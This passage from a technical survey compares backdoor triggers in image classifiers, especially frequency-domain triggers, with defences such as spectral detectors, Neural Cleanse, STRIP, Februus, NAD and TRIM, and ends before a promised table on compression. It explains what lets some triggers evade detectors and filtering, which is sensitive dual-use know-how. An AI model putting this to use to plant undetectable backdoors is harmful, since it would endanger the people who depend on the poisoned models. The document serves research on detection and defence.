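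Gao and colleagues tested Zeng and colleagues' type of detector on several attacks. The detector flagged 91.72% of images with BadNets patches, 58.2% of those with FIBA (the attack that mixes low-frequency amplitudes) and 49.96% of those with DUBA. They conclude that DUBA evades the detector because the rate is below 50%, but they give no false-alarm rate. Detecting half of the triggered images is no better than guessing only if the detector also flags half of the clean ones. If the false-alarm rate was 2.3%, as in the original CIFAR-10 test, the detector would flag a DUBA image about 22 times as often as a clean one. If an attacker submitted three DUBA images, the chance that at least one would be flagged is roughly seven in eight, assuming independent results.

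The drop in DUBA's detection rate also does not seem to come from its two wavelet levels. Gao and colleagues measured a rate of about 65% when they left out the final mixing in the cosine domain. They did not compare DUBA with a version that used only one wavelet level.

Gao and colleagues also offer pictures of the difference between clean and triggered spectra as evidence of spectral stealth. These pictures look almost black. In three other transforms, the differences became visible only after tenfold amplification, and Gao and colleagues predict that DUBA will probably evade future detectors based on such transforms. That prediction does not follow from the pictures, because a trained detector can respond to differences too small to see in a plot.

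DUBA's image quality is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues give its PSNR on CIFAR-10 as 37.98 decibels, but Liu and colleagues measured 29.35 when they used DUBA as a baseline for LADDER. In the 2023 preprint of the DUBA paper, a patch had an SSIM of 0.989 on CIFAR-10, higher than DUBA's 0.977. In the version published in 2024, the patch's SSIM is 0.970, lower than DUBA's, which is unchanged.

*3S-Attack* (2025) provides stronger evidence that a frequency-domain trigger can escape this kind of detector. The attack identifies frequencies that a classifier relies on to recognise the target class, then shifts those frequencies in other images towards their values in an image of that class. It succeeded on 94.1% of traffic signs and 97.4% of images in Animal10, a set of 128-pixel animal photographs.

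The detector flagged 1.46% of the triggered traffic signs and the same share of the clean ones. On Animal10, it flagged 0.98% of the triggered images and none of the clean ones. It detected at least 99% of the BadNets patches on both datasets.

*3S-Attack* attributes this to changing only 1% to 5% of the frequencies in the spectrum, but that can't be the whole explanation, because FTrojan changes even fewer and leaves obvious spikes. The change isn't especially weak either, since its PSNR of 32.8 decibels on traffic signs means its squared error is six to seven times FTrojan's. A likelier reason is that the changes resemble natural variation between images and don't look like anything in the detector's training set.

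The two reruns disagree about other attacks. In the DUBA paper, Gao and colleagues report detection rates of 58.2% for FIBA and 69.0% for WaNet, which warps the image. *3S-Attack* reports 99.98% and 6.11% on traffic signs. FIBA's stronger trigger in *3S-Attack* could explain the difference for that attack. Its PSNR on traffic signs was 14.6 decibels there and 30.2 in the DUBA paper, which means the squared error was about 36 times larger in *3S-Attack*. WaNet's PSNR was almost the same in both papers, so the detectors must have differed, probably in their training examples.

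### Detecting the frequencies a network responds to

*Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) presents FREAK, a detector that examines how a trained classifier uses an image's spectrum. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' detector, it needs access to the classifier. For each image, FREAK calculates how sensitive the predicted class's score is to small changes in the strength of each Fourier frequency. It marks the frequencies with the largest effects and compares their distribution with the average for 32 clean images. It uses another 128 clean images to set the normal range of variation and flags images that fall outside it.

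Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. They give the poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another. FREAK found 100% of images with FTrojan's trigger, with 1.39% false alarms, and 96.60% of those with BadNets patches, with 2.73% false alarms. It found 99.25% of images with Hammoud and Ghanem's earlier trigger, which uses the frequencies to which a clean network is most sensitive. FIBA's trigger was harder to detect, and FREAK found 90.15% of images with it, with 5.31% false alarms. Hammoud and colleagues point out that FIBA changes low frequencies, which a clean network also uses.

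The table compares results for patches and frequency-domain triggers. "Zeng-type" means a network trained on cosine spectra. The people who ran each rerun designed its newest trigger.

| Detector and test | BadNets patch | FTrojan | FIBA | Newest trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | – | – | – | 2.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues, traffic signs | 92.6% | – | – | – | 12.1% |
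| Zeng-type, Gao and colleagues | 91.7% | – | 58.2% | 50.0% (DUBA) | not given |
| Zeng-type, *3S-Attack*, traffic signs | 100% | – | 99.98% | 1.5% (3S) | 1.5% |
| Zeng-type, *3S-Attack*, Animal10 | 99.1% | – | 98.8% | 1.0% (3S) | 0% |
| FREAK, Hammoud and colleagues, ImageNet | 96.6% | 100% | 90.2% | – | 1.4–5.3% |

Detectors found the patch at least 90% of the time in every test, while rates for frequency-domain triggers ranged from 1% to 100%. Placing a trigger in the frequency domain therefore does not by itself make it hard to detect. Most of the low rates come from designers testing triggers they had built to pass the detector, and none of them put the same effort into disguising a patch. The table's only detection rate for FTrojan comes from FREAK, so it does not show how often a Zeng-type detector would find FTrojan.

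FREAK also performs poorly on some attacks. It flagged 9.11% of images with the Blend attack, against 3.91% of clean ones, and did little better than chance on WaNet. Zeng and colleagues' detector had found 96.30% of blended images on CIFAR-10. FREAK can miss even high-frequency triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes one, a fine pattern blended faintly into images whose labels stay correct. On CIFAR-10, FREAK flagged only 49.05% of images with the pattern, and 13.86% of clean ones. The paper attributes the result to the pattern's low amplitude.

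### Average spectra and single images

Designers of low-frequency triggers have mostly used average spectra to support their claims of spectral stealth. Qiao and colleagues show two spikes in the spectrum of images with FTrojan's trigger and a colour shift with FIBA's, but no visible anomaly with their own LFBA trigger. Liu and colleagues find no anomaly for LADDER in spectra averaged over many images. Neither comparison measures how often a trained spectral detector catches these triggers.

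Plots of this kind normally show each coefficient's size without its sign, which hides much of the effect of a fixed low-frequency trigger. In the idealised photograph used earlier, coefficient (4, 4) has a standard deviation of about 100 across images. Adding 27, roughly LADDER's average change, raises the coefficient's average size by less than 4% but moves its average signed value from about 0 to 27. Over 1,000 images, the change in average size is about one and a half times its standard error (the typical chance variation of an average), while the change in average signed value is more than eight times its standard error.

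To exploit this, a defender would need a group of images in which the trigger was common, and labels might provide one. If an attacker adds the trigger to 5% of CIFAR-10's training images and relabels them as one class, about a third of the images in that class will carry it. Classes also differ naturally in their average coefficients, so the idea would need testing.

Liu and colleagues propose a detector based on how steeply a single image's spectrum falls. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average slope was −1.89 for clean images, −1.69 with the BadNets patch, −1.78 with FIBA and −1.82 with either FTrojan or LADDER. The standard deviation was 0.35 to 0.38 in each group, so the groups overlap almost completely, although Liu and colleagues call the slope a feasible way to identify poisoned images. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would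 catch about 13% of patched ones, 7% of those with LADDER's trigger and 6% of those with FTrojan's. The patch changes the slope about three times as much as FTrojan does, even though FREAK detected FTrojan slightly more reliably than the patch. FTrojan changes two isolated frequencies, which a slope fitted to the whole spectrum largely misses.

### A linear test on Fourier features

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, trained a linear detector on the logarithm of each Fourier coefficient's magnitude and tested it against three attacks, using images kept out of training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of triggered images flagged and the share of clean images passed. Guessing gives 50%. One attack was a "reactivated" FTrojan, whose images they had compressed in a way that protects the trigger. In the other two, compression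 itself creates the trigger by preserving more detail in some squares of a grid than in others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivated FTrojan | Reactivated FTrojan | 58.7% |
| 2×2 compression grid | 2×2 compression grid | 86.9% |
| 8×8 compression grid | 8×8 compression grid | 71.0% |
| 8×8 compression grid | 2×2 compression grid | 60.5% |
| 8×8 compression grid | Reactivated FTrojan | 52.5% |

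A balanced accuracy of 58.7% means that the detection rate was only about 17 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. For the 2×2 grid, the gap was about 74 points. Unlike the detectors of Zeng and colleagues, these were trained on the attack they had to find, yet they transferred poorly to other attacks. When tested on the coarser grid, the detector trained on the 8×8 grid lost half of its advantage over guessing, and on FTrojan it lost nearly all of it.

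FTrojan's low score does not show that it is stealthier than a patch. Li and colleagues did not test a patch, and Zeng and colleagues' linear detector had an accuracy of only 53.9% on small images with the white square. Zeng and colleagues' six-layer network reached 94.1% on the same task, so a linear test can badly underestimate what a better detector would find. Li and colleagues' linear detector also discarded the signs and phases of the coefficients, which help to recognise a fixed texture. They caution that a trigger can look invisible and still be statistically detectable, and that poor transfer by one linear detector does not establish resistance to others.

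Tests published since then have not filled the gap. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) evaluates defences for medical images but leaves out frequency-domain attacks. Its "spectral signatures" come from a network's learned features, not from image frequencies. The detection rates for fractal triggers come from the federated simulations discussed later. DUBA is the only trigger in the tests above that was built at more than one wavelet level.

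## Tests of defences that examine the trained model or its responses

Spectral detectors look for a trigger in the image, while other defences look for signs of a backdoor in the classifier's weights, internal responses, or predictions on altered images. Guo and colleagues note that each defence usually works well only under a specific threat model. Many of the best-known defences date from around 2019, when most triggers were patches, and rely on assumptions that suit patches.

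Wang and colleagues designed FTrojan's faint, spread-out texture partly to break those assumptions, and they tested it against five of these defences. They report no results for patch triggers alongside FTrojan's, so any comparison has to take patch results from other papers, which used different networks and sometimes different versions of the defence.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the network

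Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a different team from FTrojan's despite the surnames, start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Adding the trigger sends almost any image to the target class, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger. Sending every image to an ordinary class should take a much larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest trigger that works. It alters an image x to

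$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

where Δ is a pattern of colours and the mask m sets how far each pixel moves towards it, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (replaced). The search makes the sum of the mask values as small as it can while still moving more than 99% of clean images into the class. An anomaly index then compares that sum, s, with the sums for the other classes:

$$\text{index}=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

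MAD is the median distance between each class's sum and the median of all the classes' sums. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its sum is unusually small and its index is above 2.

In the original tests, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts. One of the six was a traffic sign network with a 4×4 white square as its trigger, the same size as the baseline patch in the FTrojan paper. The reconstructed mask summed to 14.7, close to the square's 16 pixels. Detection on traffic signs failed when the square was larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image.

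For FTrojan, the index was 1.62 on traffic signs and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, against 1.33 and 1.25 for unpoisoned networks. Both backdoored networks pass, though the CIFAR-10 network does so narrowly. The patch result for traffic signs is a reasonable comparison, though not a matched one. Neural Cleanse reports no tests on CIFAR-10.

Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by adding up mask values, not by counting pixels, so a faint trigger can cover the whole image and still count as small. This weakens the FTrojan paper's explanation of its result, which is that Neural Cleanse needs a small trigger and FTrojan's covers the whole image. A mask of about 1% at every pixel, with a pattern of black and white dots, would reproduce the ripple from the earlier grey-square example, which changes a typical pixel by 1.3 levels. Over 1,024 pixels, those mask values add up to less than 11, compared with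 16 for the white block. FTrojan's default colour trigger is stronger and would need roughly 20, still far below the sums at which detection failed for large squares. A small enough mask therefore probably existed, but the search didn't find it.

ABS assumes that a few neurons carry the backdoor. It stimulates neurons one at a time, looks for any that raise one class's score whatever the image shows, and uses them to reconstruct a trigger. If that trigger moves most clean images into one class, ABS reports a backdoor. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) report detection rates above 90% in most cases, using one sample image per class. This overall figure does not show how well ABS detects a white square on a network like FTrojan's.

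On CIFAR-10, the triggers that ABS reconstructed from the FTrojan network had a success rate of 0%, but so did those from the unpoisoned network. A scan that wasn't working would produce the same results, and only running it on a network backdoored with a patch trigger could rule that out. FTrojan's designers suggest that their trigger affects many neurons, but they did not measure this. Xu and colleagues found that inconspicuous attacks still concentrated the backdoor in a few neurons, which is a reason to doubt the suggestion.

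### Checking incoming images

STRIP assumes that a trigger keeps working when someone lays other pictures over the image. It blends the incoming image with, say, 100 clean ones and records the network's class probabilities for each blend. For a clean image the predictions are uncertain and keep changing, whereas a triggered image should give the target class with near certainty every time. STRIP measures this by the average entropy

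$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class i for blend n. It flags images whose entropy falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images alone.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) set the detection threshold to flag 1% of clean images. STRIP then detected all 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a small patch, and all 2,000 patched traffic-sign images. On CIFAR-10, the highest entropy of any patched image was less than a millionth of the lowest entropy of any clean image. On handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square, STRIP missed 1.85% of the patched images.

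Against FTrojan, STRIP flagged 2.0% of triggered traffic signs and 4.10% of clean ones. It is useless on that dataset because it flagged triggered images less often than clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 22.6% of triggered images and 10.95% of clean ones, so it could still partly tell them apart.

FTrojan's designers argue that overlaying another picture changes the image's frequencies so much that the trigger stops working. But blending is linear, so the trigger is still present in the blend, though weaker and mixed with the other picture's fine detail. Two more of Gao and colleagues' tests bear on whether this should stop the trigger from working. In one, the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 70% transparency, and STRIP made no errors. In the other, the small patch was 90% transparent, which limits the change at any pixel to about 25 levels out of 255. STRIP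 missed 0.1% of those images, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Neither spreading a trigger out nor making it faint defeats STRIP on its own. FTrojan does both, and it puts its energy into finer detail than a cartoon does, so the combination may explain its result against STRIP. The other possible explanation is that FTrojan's designers wrote their own version of STRIP. Their thresholds, 0.133 and 0.30, both appear in the original STRIP results for different networks, and they report no test on a patch trigger to show that their version worked.

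Some patches get past STRIP too. When Gao and colleagues trained a patch to work on only seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes, it succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender has triggered examples to study.

Februus relies on the trigger occupying a region that can be cut out. It uses Grad-CAM to map which parts of an image contributed most to the prediction. It then removes the most influential part and fills the hole with a generative network trained on clean pictures. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) tested it with an 8×8 flower on CIFAR-10 and a Post-it note on the German traffic-sign dataset.

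| Trigger and dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 100% | 0.25% |
| FTrojan, CIFAR-10 | 86.42% | 10.60% | 99.55% | 76.73% |
| Patch, traffic signs | 96.78% | 95.13% | 100% | 0.00% |
| FTrojan, traffic signs | 97.56% | 22.15% | 88.62% | 72.82% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10.60% is about what guessing would give. FTrojan's designers attribute this to the size of the area Februus removes when a trigger covers the whole image. That explanation is incomplete, because clean accuracy is measured on images that contain no trigger. They kept Februus's default settings, whereas Doan and colleagues chose the size of the removed region separately for each task, so that accuracy on held-out images fell by less than two points. A defender who followed that procedure would not have deployed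 a filter that lowers accuracy by 75 points.

The attack success rates after Februus are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the model assigns most damaged images to the target class with or without the trigger, a rate of 76.73% is weak evidence that the backdoor survived. Interpreting the rate would also require knowing how many damaged clean images the model assigns to that class.

FTrojan's designers also say Februus assumes that triggers usually avoid the centre of the image. But when Doan and colleagues put a sticker trigger in the middle of Belgian traffic signs, Februus cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.12%.

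### Cleaning the data and repairing the network

Spectral Signatures searches the training set for poisoned images. It uses a trained network to compute each image's features and looks for images that stand out along the directions in which those features vary most. "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of the features' covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, not to image frequencies. The FTrojan paper describes this defence but reports no test of it. FTrojan's trigger could be faint in the pixels and still stand out in the features, because the attack adds the same texture to every poisoned image and the network has to learn a strong response to it.

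They also report no test of fine-pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little to classifying ordinary images and then retrains the network. Neural Cleanse tested it on a traffic sign network backdoored with a patch and found that accuracy dropped quickly. Pruning the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger worked better. Removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the patch's success rate to nearly zero but lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead cut the success rate below 1% in all four of the paper's BadNets networks and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

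Their best repair was to retrain the network on correctly labelled images containing the reconstructed trigger. One pass through a tenth of the training data lowered the patch's success rate on traffic signs from 97.40% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy from 96.51% to 92.91%. Both kinds of repair require reconstructing a trigger first, which failed with FTrojan.

Distillation can be used without reconstructing the trigger. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a teacher network trained on clean data guides the retraining of the backdoored network, so that their internal layers respond to the same parts of an image. NAD barely reduced FTrojan's success rate, from 98.46% to 98.15% on traffic signs and from 99.80% to 99.41% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by three percentage points.

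*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that NAD lowered the success rate of a patch trigger, a 3×3 white square on CIFAR-10, to 8.92%, about the level of guessing. But Abad, Franch and colleagues trained their teacher on the whole unpoisoned dataset, while the teacher in the FTrojan test learned from a small clean set. NAD was therefore probably stronger in the patch test, and the 90-point difference exaggerates any advantage FTrojan has.

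A patch can also survive weak repair. Neural Cleanse reports that the patch in its backdoored traffic sign network still succeeded on 95.69% of images after the network was retrained on a tenth of the training data without any triggers.

### Defences aimed at the frequency domain

FTrojan's designers also tested it against two defences that account for the frequency domain. In the first, they converted the training images to frequency coefficients, standardised each coefficient, and used three general-purpose outlier detectors to rank the images by how unusual they were. With 5% of the images poisoned, about 5% to 6% of the top-ranked ones were poisoned, so the rankings were little better than random.

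This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. Suppose an outlier detector adds up the squares of all 1,024 standardised coefficients in a channel. If the coefficients were independent and normally distributed, the total for the idealised 1/f² photograph would average 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. FTrojan's two changes would add only between 6 and 7. A detector that weights every coefficient equally will miss such a small increase, but a trained detector can give more weight to the two coefficients that FTrojan changes.

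The second defence filtered the training images before training. The lightest Gaussian blur, three pixels wide, held FTrojan's success to 8.45% on traffic signs and 26.38% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy was 6.39 and 17.40 points below the unfiltered level. BM3D, a denoising method that compares similar patches of an image, reduced accuracy less. At its lighter setting, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.78 points, and success stayed below 20%. FTrojan's designers present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is fair, but the filters stopped the attack on most images, and some users would accept a five-point loss of accuracy for that.

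### Defences for triggers of other shapes

Later designers have tried to avoid assuming that the trigger is small and compact. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) introduced TRIM, which needs only the classifier's predictions and no clean images. TRIM divides an incoming picture into regions with a segmentation model and leaves out any that cover more than a quarter of the picture, since these are probably the main object or the background. It paints over each remaining region in turn and marks the region as suspicious if the classifier's prediction changes. It then paints over all the marked regions together and classifies the result. TRIM also stores the features of regions it has examined to skip similar ones in later pictures.

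These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and, by default, 10% poisoning:

| Trigger | Success, no defence | Success, TRIM | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3×3 | 97.17% | 3.30% | 91.29% | 87.22% |
| BadNets, 7×7 | 98.99% | 0.55% | 82.31% | 87.20% |
| Two triggers at once | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.73% | 84.13% |
| Several scattered pieces | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.45% | 84.56% |
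| Blended | 100% | 6.13% | 90.98% | 87.87% |
| Input-Aware | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% | 86.03% |

Three other defences did worse on the 7×7 patch, leaving attack success rates between 8% and 39%. FLARE, one of the three, left the rate at 8.12% but reduced clean accuracy to 49.83%. TRIM's reported clean accuracy for that patch is five points higher than the undefended figure, which is odd because painting over parts of clean pictures should not raise accuracy that much. The undefended figure may come from a different model or training run.

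Input-Aware, which generates a different pattern for each image, was the hardest case. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute this to patterns that don't match the stored ones and are hard to isolate by region. The result for the blended trigger is more surprising, since a blend can cover the whole picture and TRIM tests one limited region at a time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out that removing part of a scattered trigger can weaken it enough to change the model's answer. Something similar may happen with a blend.

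They did not test a frequency-domain trigger, and the blended result doesn't show how well one would work. In a 224-pixel photograph, FTrojan repeats its texture in 49 tiles. Painting over less than a quarter of the picture would leave most of the tiles intact, so the classifier might still output the target class, and TRIM would then mark nothing. A CIFAR-10 image has only one tile, so removing part of it could damage the trigger more.

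TRIM can also miss a weaker trigger when a stronger one in the same picture keeps the answer unchanged. Attackers can combine trigger families, and a 2025 paper combined a patch with a frequency-domain trigger. TRIM is also slow on large photographs, where each repainting with a diffusion model takes nearly six seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for the simple method it uses on small ones.

### Other inputs that activate the backdoor

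Most tests of repair measure only whether the original trigger still works, and Abad and colleagues argued in March 2026 that this is not enough. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features before it chooses a class, which means that many different images must have similar features. If the trigger works by pushing an image's features in a certain direction, other pixel changes should be able to do the same.

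They estimated that direction by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of triggered ones. Moving a clean image's features 60% of the full distance along it raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to 90%. They then adjusted each image's pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise the target class's score and move the features in the same direction. These changes, which they call alternative triggers, still worked on most CIFAR-10 images after NAD and after BAN, a 2024 method that retrains a network while disturbing its neurons.

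| Attack | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92% | 63.38% | 11.73% | 80.88% |
| Blend | 7.86% | 79.11% | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| WaNet | 10.37% | 68.06% | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| Input-Aware | 10.43% | 85.02% | 21.13% | 74.22% |

However, even when nobody has poisoned the training data, someone with access to a network can usually find a small change to a given image that pushes it into a chosen class. Abad and colleagues also calculate a new change for every image. They checked that the original triggers don't work on clean networks, but they don't report testing their own attack on one. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 63.38% comes from the backdoor.

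They argue that following the backdoor's direction in the features separates the two cases, but it probably can't do so alone, because that direction also strongly raises the target class's score. Almost any successful push towards the class is therefore likely to follow it to some extent.

In the older Neural Cleanse experiments, each reconstructed trigger was a single pattern that worked on more than 97.5% of images, and no class in the clean networks had an unusually small reconstructed trigger. In two face recognition networks, the original triggers covered 7% of the image, but the reconstructed triggers appeared in different places and had masks less than a sixth as large. A backdoor can therefore respond to patterns that the attacker never chose. This mismatch also affected repair in one of these networks, where pruning guided by the reconstructed trigger lowered that trigger's success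 rate to 10.1%, while the original still worked on 87.3% of images.

A convincing test of repair would try the original trigger, search the repaired network again for small patterns that work on every image, and run any per-image attack on both the repaired network and a clean network of the same design. Only a success rate above the clean network's would count as evidence that some of the backdoor remains.

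## Tests of survival under shifting, filtering and compression

Even when nobody is defending against backdoors, software usually crops, resizes and compresses a photograph before it reaches the classifier, and a trigger has to survive these changes to work. Researchers have tested whether triggers survive mostly by altering triggered images just before the network classifies them, and sometimes by altering the training images too.

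### Moving and recolouring a patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a backdoor in VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, using a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack succeeded on every test image with the square in that corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, the success rate fell below 50%.

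They also changed the shade of the grey pixels, which was 128 in training. Darker pixels sharply reduced the success rate, but brighter ones, which made the pattern stronger, made almost no difference, so the network had not memorised an exact colour.

Shifting a fixed pattern by a single pixel can be enough to break it. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) pasted a small butterfly into the bottom left corner of photographs of deer and relabelled them as horses. They then tested the butterfly in four positions, with 1,000 images for each.

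| Position of the butterfly at test time | Success |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

The image border may explain part of this. A pattern in the corner touches two edges, and moving it by one pixel leaves a strip of background between it and an edge, which did not occur in training.

The weakness comes from fixing the patch's position in the training images rather than from patches as such. Xiang and colleagues trained a second network with the butterfly at varied positions, and the trigger succeeded on 98.0% of test images in which it was placed at random. Clean accuracy was 86.9%, close to the 87.2% of the network trained with a fixed position.

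### Flipping and shrinking as defences

A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move everything in the image at once. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tried doing this before classification by either flipping the image left to right or shrinking it by a few pixels and padding it with black borders of random width, so that the picture lands in a random position. The results below are for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. "Varied training" means that they also flipped and shrank the poisoned images at random during training.

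| Defence | Patch | Patch, varied training | Blend | Blend, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels | 14.9% | 100% | 18.2% | 100% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels | 1.5% | 100% | 1.8% | 99.5% |

Flipping lowered the patched network's clean accuracy by half a point, and shrinking by four pixels lowered it by 2.7 points. Both defences require little computation, and neither needs clean data or access to the network's weights.

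The results for shrinking are consistent with the patch working only at or near its original position. A 30-pixel image fits into a 32-pixel frame in nine positions, one of which puts the patch back in its corner. If all nine are equally likely, the patch returns to its corner 11% of the time, which is below the 14.9% success rate in the table and the 22.7% measured with a VGG-19. A 28-pixel image has 25 possible positions, and the success rate was under 2%.

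The Blend attack failed in the same way, so a trigger spread over the image still depends on its position. A third attack, with a symmetrical trigger, still worked on 98.8% of flipped images but on only 4.8% of images shrunk by four pixels.

Varied training defeated both defences. An honest trainer who uses random flips and crops might defeat them by accident too. The flipping defence would then probably fail against a patch, since the network would have seen the patch in both bottom corners.

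### Photographed triggers

Li, Zhai and colleagues also printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The network with ordinary training did not give the target class, but the network with varied training gave it for every photograph. They show a few examples and report no success rate over a larger set.

The earlier success of a Post-it note on a real stop sign is consistent with this. Gu and colleagues' network had probably learned a trigger that was not tied to one position in the frame, because signs appear at different sizes and places in road photographs and a square attached to a sign moves with it.

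Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, argue that faint digital triggers are a poor choice for physical attacks because blur, compression, noise and rephotographing easily destroy small changes. They recommend a visible object that suits the scene, such as a red flower in a picture of a dog, which an attacker could replace with a real flower. Their argument is reasonable for textures like FTrojan's, but visibility alone does not determine whether a trigger survives. In the filtering tests below, a light blur defeats a plainly visible patch but not an almost invisible low-frequency trigger.

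The FTrojan paper suggests a physical version of the trigger, a nearly transparent film printed with the texture, but does not test it. At the frequencies FTrojan uses, the film's stripes would have to line up almost exactly with the camera's pixels.

Neither these experiments nor the filtering and compression studies that follow involved a deployed system. The researchers supplied all the networks, datasets and processing steps themselves.

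### What a one-pixel shift does to a frequency-domain trigger

Moving a 32-pixel image sideways by one pixel changes the phase of the cosine with index k, which has k half-waves, by

$$\Delta\phi=\frac{180^\circ\times k}{32}$$

which is 84 degrees for index 15 and 174 degrees for index 31, the two indices in FTrojan's trigger. Apart from effects at the edge of the image, the shift multiplies the original coefficient by the cosine of this angle. The rest of the pattern's energy goes into other coefficients.

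The same arithmetic applies to a blur. A common light blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ in each direction. This multiplies a cosine of index k by (1 + cos Δφ)/2 in each direction. The table shows how much of a coefficient of 30 remains after the blur.

| Coefficient | Phase change from a one-pixel shift | Left after the shift | Left after the light blur |
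|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 22.5° | 27.7 | 27.8 |
| (15, 15) | 84.4° | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| (31, 31) | 174.4° | −29.9 | 0.0 |

The shift nearly removes the middle-frequency coefficient and reverses the sign of the highest one, but weakens the low-frequency coefficient by less than a tenth. A left-to-right flip reverses the signs of the middle- and highest-frequency coefficients because their indices, 15 and 31, are odd, and cosines with odd indices change sign when mirrored.

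Resizing damages the finest texture even more. A grid of pixels can't hold more than one half-wave per pixel, and index 31 has 31 half-waves in 32 pixels. Shrinking the image by one pixel brings the texture to that limit, and shrinking it to 28 pixels takes it well past, so the software either averages the texture away or turns it into a coarser pattern. The index 15 component would survive, but its stripes would narrow to the width of those at index 17.

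A shifted FTrojan trigger may still work. A convolutional filter can respond to a fine texture wherever it occurs, and a texture that alternates from pixel to pixel looks much the same after a shift. A network that averages such responses over the whole image might hardly be affected. Random cropping in training would also expose the network to shifted versions of the trigger. However, many networks discard every second position between layers, which can make them sensitive to one-pixel shifts.

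Li, Zhai and colleagues did not test a fixed-frequency trigger, and the studies that tested FTrojan filtered and compressed the triggered images but did not shift them. The predicted fragility to blurring has therefore been confirmed several times, but the predicted fragility to shifts has not been tested directly.

### Why JPEG removes faint textures

JPEG splits each channel of an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the cosine transform to every block. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The rounding discards information, and any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero.

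FTrojan adds 30 to a coefficient that covers a tile of 32×32 pixels, which is 900 units of energy. The tile contains sixteen JPEG blocks, so each block receives about 56 units on average. Even if all of that fell on one coefficient of the block, it would add only √56, or 7.5. JPEG rounds a coefficient to zero when it is smaller than half the quantization step. In the standard settings for colour, the step at most middle and high frequencies is 99 at quality 50 and about 20 at quality 90, so half a step is 49.5 and about 10 respectively. Photographs usually have little fine colour detail of their own, so the coefficient tends to round to zero even with the trigger added, and the texture vanishes.

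The (31, 31) texture is strongest in the middle of the tile, where it adds about 10 to one coefficient in each central block, which is borderline for surviving compression at quality 90. But many JPEG encoders first halve the resolution of the colour channels, which completely removes a pattern this fine.

A low-frequency trigger of the same strength also adds only about 7.5 to a typical block, mostly to the coefficient for the block's average level. The quantization step for that coefficient is 16 or 17 at quality 50, so the addition is again less than half a step. The trigger survives because the photograph's own coefficient is usually large and can lie anywhere between two steps. Adding 7.5 moves the rounded value to the next step in a little under half of the blocks and changes nothing in the others. Averaged over many blocks, the trigger keeps close to its original strength, with some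 added noise.

A 4×4 white patch on a grey background survives compression at quality 50 because it raises the average-level coefficient of its JPEG block by 256, or about sixteen quantization steps.

### Filtering and compressing the test images

Liu and colleagues ran the widest matched comparison in their LADDER paper. They trained each network on unprocessed CIFAR-10 images, then applied eight kinds of processing to the test images. FIBA mixes in low-frequency amplitudes from another image, and DUBA is the trigger built at two wavelet levels. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the network with the patch backdoor. The other networks' clean accuracy fell by roughly similar amounts in most rows.

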